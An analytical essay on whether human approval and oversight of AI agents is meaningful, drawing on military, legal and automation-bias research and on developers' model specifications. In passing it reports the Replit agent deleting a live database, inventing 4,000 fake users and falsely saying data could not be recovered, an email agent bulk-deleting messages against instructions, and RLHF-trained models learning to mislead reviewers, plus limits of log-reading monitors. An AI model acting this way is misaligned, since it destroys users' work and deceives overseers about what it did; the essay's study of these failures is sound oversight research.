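The studies also cover less than sceptics sometimes assume. They test predictions of a defined outcome, such as whether a defendant will appear in court, so the researchers could count who was right. A formula might predict better than the manager which tenants will eventually pay, but it can't settle whether the owner should forgo £2,000 for a sick man's sake, because that isn't a prediction. The studies are therefore strong evidence against relying on people for accuracy, but much weaker evidence against letting them choose their aims.

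A deeper form of scepticism holds that human judgement has only ever been valuable for its results, so people should give it up wherever AI systems get better ones. Zhu and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that even if AI did and checked a task more reliably without human help, people would still need to understand the task to form preferences, govern themselves and satisfy their curiosity. They add that future institutions may allocate responsibilities differently, so their case doesn't require permanent human authority over everything AI does. But people can understand decisions without making them, as a tenants' association could by studying how an agent handles arrears. The argument from Zhu and colleagues is therefore a better reason for openness than for keeping the judgement in human hands.

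### Being right and being entitled

Even a system that always made better decisions than people might not be entitled to make them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks a supposed expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Joseph Raz's answer is more favourable to experts, and perhaps to machines. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people act better on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they rely on their own judgement. A good enough agent might pass this test for filing or for choosing an electricity tariff. But Raz excludes matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. How generous the owner should be to a sick tenant is plausibly such a matter, at least within the law. The same reasoning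 supports Li and colleagues' claim that a change of goal needs authority from a person or institution.

The tenant also needs a way to object. Weizenbaum warned in 1972, in a passage that Berry quotes, that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. The tenant needs someone who has the power to change the decision and who has to give him an answer, so a clerk who can only repeat the agent's reasons wouldn't be enough.

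Legitimacy in this sense gives people the power to set the goal, hear appeals and withdraw the agent's authority, without having to make every interpretation themselves. If a parliament voted to let a system settle small claims, with an appeal to a judge, it would be hard to call the arrangement illegitimate just because a person hadn't decided each claim. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She sees it as a reason to ask how people came to trust one another so little. A poll isn't a mandate, and handing over the legislature is riskier than handing over small claims because the legislature would have to take the power back.

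### Staying able to take over

Taking power back also requires people who can still do the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect polyps in colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in workload, may explain part of the fall.

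Evidence on how AI assistance affects learning is mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who had used AI without restrictions did worse when they had to work without it, and another in which a structured AI tutor improved learning. They caution that neither result shows what AI assistance does in general. Whether the assistance is designed to teach seems to matter.

The manager's ability to judge hardship is worth preserving because she needs it to set the policy and to notice when the agent applies it badly. Not every skill is worth preserving, and few people regret being slow at long division. The manager could stay in practice by deciding every tenth case herself before looking at the agent's proposal. That would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and it might not improve any decisions that month.

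### The commander and the lieutenant

Armies have long delegated interpretation without giving up responsibility. A commander states what an operation is for and what result she wants, and her subordinates work out how to achieve it when the situation changes. Some officials want to extend this practice to machines. Davidovic reports that when the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that directs autonomous vehicles, it wanted to let people "work the way they already command", in plain language. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector sets subgoals such as surveillance and interception, then reorders them when a new aircraft appears on the radar, much as a good air officer would.

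The comparison with a military commander suggests that people can be responsible for a goal without making every interpretation themselves. A commander isn't to blame for everything her lieutenant does, but she has to answer for choosing him, for the orders she gave and for what she did once she knew of a problem. This arrangement is acceptable mostly because of what she can expect from him.

A commander and her lieutenant have trained together, or at least in the same way. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command. An AI agent can satisfy these principles in part. It may know the manual better than the lieutenant does, and its developer can test it on thousands of simulated operations. But the commander has usually had no part in its training, and the developer may replace it with a new version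 that behaves differently. From her experience with a lieutenant, she can predict a lot about what he will do in a new situation. She has less reason to be confident in her predictions about an agent whose answers can change with the wording of a question.

The lieutenant can also explain himself to her and to an inquiry. An agent can give an account too, even if an incomplete one, but nobody has shown that it can take responsibility for it. If the lieutenant fires on civilians against her orders, he is to blame, whatever her own share. If an agent does so, we have to look for someone to blame among people who weren't there.

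Sanctions are the condition that an agent is least able to meet. A lieutenant has stakes in Smith's sense, because he may lose his rank or freedom and often shares the danger that his decisions create. Retraining or withdrawing an agent changes what it does next, but doesn't give it anything to fear.

People do sometimes delegate to helpers that meet neither of these last two conditions. A shepherd sends a dog to gather the flock and lets it choose its path. The dog can't explain itself, and no one holds it to account, yet nobody thinks the shepherd irresponsible, because he has watched this dog work on many hills, can see it now, and can call it back before it drives a sheep over an edge. The manager could delegate the reminders on similar terms, but an agent that works through forty accounts overnight is out of her sight, and she can't call back a notice that has already reached the court.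 Davidovic doubts that a commander's judgement would have much effect once agents take over interpreting battlefield data. Where the helper has nothing to lose and nobody is watching, the limits that people set beforehand have to provide the restraint that would otherwise come from a lieutenant's conscience and fear of punishment.

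## Is it enough that a person approves the result?

The manager of the rented flats told her agent to refer evictions to her so that she could decide them herself. Suppose the agent sends her a one-page summary of each case, with a button marked "approve". The summary for the man in hospital lists three missed payments and two unanswered reminders, but it leaves out the letter from his ward. She reads it carefully, finds nothing wrong and approves the notice. She formally made the decision, but the agent largely determined it by choosing what to include in the summary.

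Davidovic has made the fullest argument that this kind of approval is worth little. She writes about the military kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. She is mainly concerned with AI agents that do data fusion, which means combining camera feeds, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of what is happening.

### How authority moves to the agent

Davidovic separates two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally. Epistemic authority, in her unusual sense, is the right and the obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices. She argues that the features that make agents attractive to armies (initiative, interpretation, goal-oriented behaviour and dynamic memory) shift both kinds of authority from people to the agent.

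Earlier systems requested human input at thresholds a person had set, whereas an agent with initiative decides when to request it. For example, if its memory records that tree shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle last time, it may accept lower confidence or send another sensor without consulting anyone. A programmer can add an explicit rule about when to consult a person, but the language model may still have to interpret it.

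The agent also interprets the evidence. A drone might show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request points to a different number. The agent could conclude that the discrepancy is significant, and the operator might see only that conclusion. The agent also sets its own subgoals, so it ends up pursuing its own restatement of what the commander wanted. Its memory affects how it interprets new evidence. It may rate a sector as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because new radar data resemble a pattern that came before an ambush, a comparison that no commander or developer chose.

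People want human judgement for different reasons, such as safety or dignity, so Davidovic looks for a minimum requirement that all of them should accept. Her minimum is that somebody's judgement must be a key part of both the explanation of the outcome and its justification. By explanation she means the ordinary kind, the factors anyone would mention first if asked why the missile hit this truck and not that one. It isn't enough that the outcome wouldn't have happened without a certain person, because that is true of whoever charged the battery as well as whoever pressed the button.

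According to Davidovic, the intentions behind the mission and the data about possible targets mainly explain a strike. If an agent processes both, the human judgement left in that part of the kill chain explains very little.

She supports this with a case from criminal law. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. He doesn't mention that a video gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. The prosecutor wrote and submitted the charging papers, but to understand why it happened, we have to look at what the officer left out.

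The officer's omission was serious, but an agent may not leave out anything important when it selects material. If a prosecutor receives a full and fair file, their judgement explains the charge even though someone else compiled the file. Clerks and staff officers have always filtered what their superiors read. Davidovic's argument can allow for this because a clerk's selection is also a human judgement and belongs in the explanation. If an agent makes the selection, however, it might be that no person ever considered the alibi.

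Her condition also gives different results for different orders. If a commander orders a strike on a particular bridge and the agent picks the drone and the route, the commander's judgement is still the obvious explanation of why the bridge was hit. Her judgement is no longer the obvious explanation of why a target was hit if she tells the agent to rank the threats in a valley and approves whatever comes top. The argument is therefore strongest where the agent chooses whom the action affects, as the manager's agent does when it sorts out the arrears.

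### Judgement before, during and after

Davidovic considers the objection that people have already exercised their judgement when they design and test the agent. She agrees that a person needn't decide at every step, but thinks the earlier judgement stops serving its purpose once the agent's actions are far enough removed from it. When an agent keeps revising its subgoals based on its memory, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can adequately explain what it did. She doesn't say how far is too far, but calls this one of the most important questions in the debate.

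Her reply works less well for limits than for goals, because judgement exercised in advance can explain very well why something didn't happen. Suppose the manager's software blocks any notice to a tenant whose file contains a hospital letter. If the man keeps his flat, the person who wrote that rule is a large part of the reason, even if she wrote it a year ago and never heard of him.

Another objection is that people could watch the agent while it works. Davidovic accepts that real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgement. But she expects people to need other agents for this, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. The people in charge would then be judging whether the monitoring agents were performing as expected, which is a different question from whether the truck is a legitimate target and takes different training to answer.

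The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision. She answers it with the example of the police officer. A commander who reasons well, but only about the subset of data an agent has chosen, is in the same position as the prosecutor.

Davidovic concludes that nominal oversight or a final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" in these cases, and that insisting on it distracts from measures that might work. She would prefer better testing, restrictions that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and a limit on how far removed human judgement can be from the outcome. She thinks using these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations can't be justified for the foreseeable future, but she regards a ban as unrealistic. Elsewhere she sees real value in human control, for example over systems that recognise objects and pick targets for single-use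 weapons.

Her argument is conceptual, and Lattice, the platform from the defence company Anduril that she uses as her illustration, may not contain such an agent. The evidence of demand is better, as she quotes an American military strategy of January 2026 that calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Experiments would be needed to show whether a reviewer would notice what such an agent had left out, and she doesn't report any.

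### What governments have agreed to

Davidovic measures agents against the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which comes from United Nations talks in Geneva. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. She used the draft *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Under this draft, people in a responsible chain of command would assess the legal obligations and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The system could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. States would also try to prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

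The draft didn't require a person to approve each strike. It defined these weapons as ones that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so people would have to exercise much of their judgement earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked governments whether the phrase allows this in some situations. A data-fusion agent that leaves the last step to a person seems to fall outside the definition. Davidovic's case against such agents therefore depends more on the requirement's purposes than on its wording.

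The experts adopted a final text by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Their removal is a loss for anyone who wants judgement in advance to count, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had tied the same four properties to the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

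Governments also interpret the remaining wording differently. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility in how human judgement is exercised. In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate calls human control important but wants each state to choose its form. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says the wording does not require constant direct control or go beyond existing law.

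The treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November without settling this. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

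The American rule, Directive 3000.09 (Davidovic cites the 2023 version), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also leaves room for judgement at a distance, because what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The manager could not use either formula to decide whether her click on a summary is enough.

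### What reviewers miss

Governments have also relied on human review for civilian algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thought that the promise of oversight made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools. He proposed that before using a tool, an agency should have to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then submit its case to democratic review.

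In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured part of this problem by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were accurate and visible throughout, and some students also had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right. These students missed 41% of the events the computer failed to report, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the computer's instructions contradicted the gauges, students followed the instructions about two-thirds of the time.

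Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involve older systems, but a simple calculation shows why the pattern could persist.

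Suppose that the manager reviews 1,000 proposals. She corrects 60% of the agent's mistakes, and wrongly overturns 2% of its sound proposals.

| | Agent wrong in 5% of cases | Agent wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 50 | 10 |
| Mistakes she fails to correct | 20 | 4 |
| Sound proposals she overturns | 19 | about 20 |
| Mistakes after review | 39 | about 24 |

The same review removes about a fifth of the worse agent's mistakes and more than doubles the better agent's. If e is the agent's error rate, d the share of errors she corrects and f the share of sound proposals she spoils, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

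d × e > f × (1 − e)

If all mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer has to be more and more careful not to do more harm than good as agents improve. But suppose every mistake by the agent is a wrongful eviction, every mistake the reviewer adds is a delayed notice, and an eviction is ten times as bad. Her review then reduces the harm done by the better agent's mistakes from 100 to about 60. A person who can only stop an action may be worth having even when she is less accurate than the system, provided that stopping does little harm.

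Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases and advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for those who received correct advice. The result shows that trained professionals let through many errors that they were supposed to catch. A better model would make this weakness matter less often but would not remove it, since the researchers chose the errors. The comparison doesn't show that the doctors would have done better on their own, because the other group had help too.

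A reviewer may also face work that has been shaped to win her approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a common training method that rewards answers people rate highly. Reviewers had three to ten minutes per answer. After the models were trained this way, reviewers wrongly accepted their incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems, although the models had become no better at the tasks. The models had not been asked to deceive, but had learned what reviewers approve.

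Someone reviewing an agent's work also has a long series of steps to check. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use agents for everyday jobs such as booking flights and making payments. Users could take part in planning, execution, or both. Taking part in the execution helped when the plan was good, but people too easily trusted bad plans that looked plausible. This is a concern for products that show the user a neat plan and ask for approval with one click.

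Better displays may help less than people feel they do. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display of a computer-using agent's actions. Reviewers found errors faster with it and were more confident in their verdicts, but the verdicts were hardly more accurate. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reading aid for court judgments on sixteen people without legal training. The participants finished their tasks faster than with an ordinary document and felt they understood the decision better, but their measured comprehension didn't reliably differ. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Still, a reviewer's confidence is evidently a poor measure of how well she has reviewed.

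*Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users weren't checking them. But someone who has just approved forty requests in a row is badly prepared to judge the next one.

### Approving the steps but not the sum

Even a reviewer who checks every request properly can end up with a result she would never have approved. Suppose the agent in the project folder asks the researcher for permission to copy the interview recordings to an archive, and then to delete the originals. She agrees to both. An hour later, the agent reports that the archive is full and asks to remove files that nobody has opened for 180 days and that also exist elsewhere. It is using a list of duplicates made before the originals were deleted, so the list still includes the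 recordings. She approves, and the recordings are gone. Each request looked reasonable, but the agent never asked for permission to delete the only copies.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) uses the Replit incident to explain this gap. The investor Jason Lemkin had spent more than a week using Replit's coding agent to build a product on top of a database of business contacts. He had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also made up 4,000 fake users to hide the damage and falsely told him that the data couldn't be recovered.

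In Huang's analysis, people authorise a task, software grants permissions for single operations, and the harm lies in the outcome. Lemkin authorised an agent to build a database application. The agent took many individually plausible steps, and the software never checked whether he had meant to authorise the whole sequence. Huang imagines an approval record that lists 47 approved operations but doesn't show what they lead to.

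The analysis is sound, but the incident only partly illustrates it. Lemkin hadn't approved every operation, and he had explicitly forbidden changes. Deleting live data is also the sort of single step that a confirmation request could have caught. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the databases that the agent works on from the ones that customers' products use. The agent now can't reach the live data by accident, so a user doesn't have to recognise the dangerous request among the harmless ones.

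An agent can also lose a restriction it was given. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. Anyone who checked that instruction would have found it clear, but the agent's memory dropped it, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

One remedy is to let people approve results instead of steps. Huang mentions coding tools that ask the user to agree on an end state before they write any code, and a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should delegate a task unless software can verify its outcome. In Huang's view, if the outcome can't be formally specified, the user has granted a licence rather than defined a task. By that standard, nearly every request in ordinary language is a licence, including the request for a clean folder. In a weaker but more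 practical version, the agent could pause before its last step and show the researcher a list of the files that will no longer exist anywhere. She couldn't specify a clean folder in advance, but she would notice at once that forty interviews were on the list. This works only if ordinary software compiles the list from the disk and not from the agent's notes.

### What a reviewer needs

The list helps because it gives her evidence the agent didn't select. Such evidence also helped staff on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.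 They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. In some cases they overrode the system even though this required a supervisor's approval.

The students in the flight simulation also had independent evidence and often ignored it. One difference is that the hotline staff had to gather information from the caller as part of their job, whereas the students could leave the gauges to the computer. A reviewer is probably more likely to use her own evidence if she has to form a view before she sees the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the more effective ones less. A company that chooses its review screen by customer satisfaction may therefore choose a less effective one.

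Time matters too. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to respond to an AI's prediction of a student's performance. With more time, people were more likely to depart from wrong predictions. But spending a few more seconds on a simple prediction is very different from reading an agent's log. The students in the simulator also had time to look at a gauge, so more time probably helps only a reviewer who has something to check and a reason to check it.

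The effort needed to disagree also affects whether people approve a result. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Some only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to supply the correction. Those who had to supply corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. An employer could let reviewers send a case back without having to solve it, and avoid choosing the staff who are most enthusiastic about AI as reviewers.

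Rejecting a result can also be hard for reasons that don't show on a screen. If the manager's employer counts how many notices she sends and asks her to justify every one she holds back, it is always easier for her to approve. She may then also be blamed for evictions she had no real chance of preventing. The hotline staff show that people sometimes object even when it is inconvenient, but their work concerned children who might be in danger, and few reviewers have such a strong reason to resist.

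To review a case properly, the manager would have to open the tenant's file or telephone him before reading the agent's summary. If that takes 20 minutes per case, all forty would take over 13 hours, and she would soon be skimming. If the agent refers only the four cases that could end in eviction, she needs 80 minutes. Her judgement would then meet Davidovic's condition in the cases she sees, because what she learned from the file would explain why the man in hospital kept or lost his flat. But the agent may treat a "final reminder" that starts the legal notice period for an eviction as a routine reminder, and so not refer it to her.

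## When should a system stop and ask?

An agent can refer a case to a person only if it recognises that the case needs human judgement. When it is uncertain, asking is one of its possible actions, so a designer can compare the value of asking with the value of its other options.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent in the project folder has gathered a batch of old files. The researcher may want them gone, or she may still need one of them. The agent can delete the batch, move it to an archive, or ask her and then choose based on her answer. The numbers below are invented and measure the benefit to her. Asking lowers the benefit by 1 because it interrupts her.

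| | She wants the files gone | She needs one of them | Expected value if there is a 0.9 probability that she wants them gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −30 | 6 |
| Archive | 6 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Ask first | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |

Deleting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and archiving is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2. If the agent asks, it can delete the files when she wants them gone and archive them when she doesn't. Subtracting 1 for asking, this is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 − 1 = 8.8. Asking is therefore the best option, even though the agent could have guessed the answer nine times out of ten.

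Let p be the probability that she wants the files gone, and c the amount asking reduces her payoff. If she needs a file, she gets 8 (before subtracting c) when the agent asks first and −30 when it deletes at once, a difference of 38. Deleting without asking is therefore better than asking only if 38 × (1 − p) < c, which for c = 1 means p above about 0.974. By similar reasoning, archiving without asking is better than asking only if 4p < c, which means p below 0.25. Between those two values, the agent should ask.

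If she is in a meeting and the penalty for interrupting her is 3, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.75 and about 0.92. If the penalty is more than about 3.6, the agent should never ask, however uncertain it is.

Making an action reversible can remove the need to ask. Suppose deleted files stay in a bin for thirty days, so a wrong deletion takes her only a few minutes to undo and is still worth 5. At p = 0.9, deleting is then worth 9.5, more than asking.

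### What the sum leaves out

The agent estimates the 0.9 from her words, the files and whatever it remembers about her, so the figure is itself an interpretation. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that she wants the files gone, but is right only 90% of the time when it is that sure. It will delete them, expecting a value of 9.2, and get 6 on average. An overconfident agent asks too rarely, and may not find out because it misses the answers that would reveal its mistakes.

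The agent's numbers are interpretations too. A loss of 30 might be right for a budget but far too low for the only copy of an interview. The team promised the interviewees that it would destroy the recordings, so they might consider archiving the harmful choice. If a model's reading is only a proposal, as Razeghi argues, so are these numbers. But if the agent had to check every number with the researcher, it would ask more questions than it avoided. A deployer can prevent this by deciding some answers in advance, for instance by requiring the agent to ask before it deletes the only copy of a file.

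The sum also assumes that she answers correctly. If she clicks "yes" without reading, asking is worth only 5, because the system deletes the files anyway and has also interrupted her. The sum also leaves out who is entitled to decide. If some of the files belong to another team, the researcher isn't entitled to delete them, even if the probability that she wants them gone is 0.99.

### When the record can't settle the matter

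An agent may also depart from its goal without encountering anything it would think to ask about. Li and colleagues address this problem in their October 2026 paper. They call any point where outside information or judgement enters a system's work an "anchor", and they try to establish when a system needs one.

The agent's log might record that it copied the recordings to a folder called "archive" and then deleted the originals. That folder could be the university's permanent store or a temporary disk that is emptied every Sunday. The log would be identical either way, so a monitor that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Adding another monitor that reads the same log doesn't help.

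This is essentially the whole proof of Proposition 1 in the paper, where the example is a coding agent that reaches a service through an alias and can't see whether the alias points to the right service. The result holds for systems of any size or design, provided that the monitor has no information beyond the record and that the possible situations include two that leave the same record but call for opposite verdicts. Li and colleagues accept that somebody has to show this for each deployment. In some tasks, such as checking a formal proof, the record contains everything needed for the verdict, so the proposition doesn't apply.

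Its certification standard is also strict, since the monitor must never be wrong about any possible run. A monitor that catches 98% of departures from the goal fails this standard but could still be very useful.

The missing information could come from a short program that looks up which disk "archive" points to, rather than from a person. Proposition 1 shows only that some systems need outside information, although the paper's subtitle describes human judgement as a structural requirement of autonomous AI.

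The paper's other impossibility result concerns certifying a system in advance. A system could run another program in the background and switch to a different goal if that program ever finishes. Certifying that the system will keep its goal for ever would require establishing that the program never finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no algorithm can correctly certify every system of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that checks have to continue while a system is running.

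The theorem concerns an unlimited future. In the same model, a certifier could check any fixed number of steps, such as an afternoon of filing, by simulating them. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a person could succeed where every algorithm fails, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a separate argument.

### Thirteen steps

How often to check depends on how reliable the agent is between checks. Li and colleagues divide its work into steps, such as one round of editing and testing a piece of code. They assume that each step is correct with a probability of at least p, provided every earlier step since the last check was correct. All of the next L steps are then correct with a probability of at least p^L. If a designer wants that probability to be at least τ, the longest permissible gap between checks is

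L* = floor(ln τ / ln p)

where "floor" means rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the division gives about 13.5, so the agent may take 13 steps before a check.

A τ of 0.5 is very tolerant, because it allows up to half of these stretches of work to contain a mistake when they reach the check. If the designer chooses 0.9 instead, the gap shrinks to 2 steps. At a τ of 0.99, it is zero, because a single step isn't reliable enough. If the agent improves to p = 0.99, a τ of 0.5 allows 68 steps. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't determine which τ a designer should choose, and the paper presents that choice as a design convention.

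This many mistakes are tolerable only if the checks correct them. In the paper's illustration, a task has 100 steps with a check at least every 13, and each check has at least a 99% chance of correcting a mistake. The risk that any of the eight checks leaves a mistake uncorrected is then at most 3.8%. The manager who reviewed her agent's proposals about arrears corrected only 60% of its mistakes. If the checks in the illustration corrected mistakes at that rate, the risk could be as high as 82%.

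A single check after all 100 steps has a smaller limit, about 1%. Li and colleagues explain that the 3.8% includes mistakes that one check misses and a later check repairs, while the 1% covers only mistakes that remain at the end. The limits therefore can't show which schedule is better. Checking along the way has practical advantages, because a check at the end comes too late to save a deleted file, and redoing 13 steps takes less time than redoing 100.

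The assumption that p stays the same roughly fits METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues cite these estimates, which are that the model succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 55 minutes, and at 80% of those that take about 20. If the model's chance of failing were the same in every minute of a task, a 50% success rate at 55 minutes would imply 80% at about 18 minutes. However, the model dates from early 2025, and the estimates are averages over many software tasks.

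A constant p is a poor assumption for the folder, because listing 900 files and deleting forty recordings would each count as one step. Li and colleagues also call for a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever it comes in the sequence. That rule would protect the recordings much better than a check every 13 steps.

### Who may change the goal

None of this mathematics determines who may change the goal. Li and colleagues distinguish between clarifying an intention, which supplies information, and revising a goal, which requires the principal's authority. An agent is seeking clarification when it asks whether "clean up" includes the recordings, but it has changed the goal if it starts building a searchable database because it decides the team would be better off with one, even if the database would be useful.

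This claim is normative, and it follows partly from how Li and colleagues define their terms. They take the goal to be whatever standard the principal has set, and they consider only AI systems that serve human purposes. Someone who thought a wise enough system should correct its principal's goals would disagree with them about authority rather than about a theorem. They leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate.

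The distinction is hard to apply when the principal hasn't made up her mind, but asking her is still useful because it prompts her to decide.

### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI believes that models that apply instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw, while models that secretly decide what users really want become paternalistic. A model must never confuse its prediction of what a user wants with a decision the user has made.

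Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help making an essay flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

Both companies also want their models to infer aims that a user hasn't stated, but they limit what a model may do about them. Anthropic's example is a user who asks Claude to fix a bug. She presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user is comparing job offers. The model may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours,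 if it states these assumptions and lets her correct them. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec allowed a model to advise a user on a difficult situation with a colleague, but not to message the colleague on its own initiative.

OpenAI defines scope more formally. *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, comparing an agent to a consultant who works under an agreed scope of work. Under the October 2025 version, the scope specifies which subgoals an agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. It also includes a time limit, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. In one example, which the 2026 version retains, an agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip to London. Clubic reports that the model may not exceed such limits even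 when doing so would benefit the user.

This means an agent can't use the value-of-asking calculation to decide whether to exceed its scope. It can't justify spending $4,300, for example, by working out that the traveller would be grateful. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within what its principals have asked for and authorised, and to avoid high-stakes actions they would prohibit if asked. A budget is easier to enforce than this test, because ordinary software can block a payment above $4,000. Anthropic's test covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but it relies on the model to predict what people would say. OpenAI's approach also requires some such predictions, because it accepts implicit as well as explicit agreement to a scope.

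To limit side effects, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models to prefer reversible actions, make backups and try a dry run before irreversible steps. In one example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Some users would find this fussy, since she specifically asked to delete the emails.

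Infobae reports that the 2026 version makes the control of side effects a user-level principle, which a user or developer can explicitly override. In the 2025 version it was a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override. The researcher could now presumably tell her agent to stop worrying about temporary files. But if she is tired of questions, she may also switch off the one that would have saved her recordings.

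Anthropic's constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and that Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while it continues with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also says the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a potentially destructive action. The folder calculation supports this, since the possible loss of 30 is the main reason to ask.

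OpenAI's new examples also include cases where a model should not ask. In one, a user has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she then requests a chocolate fondant, the model should ask once and place the order if she confirms. If she orders cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask.

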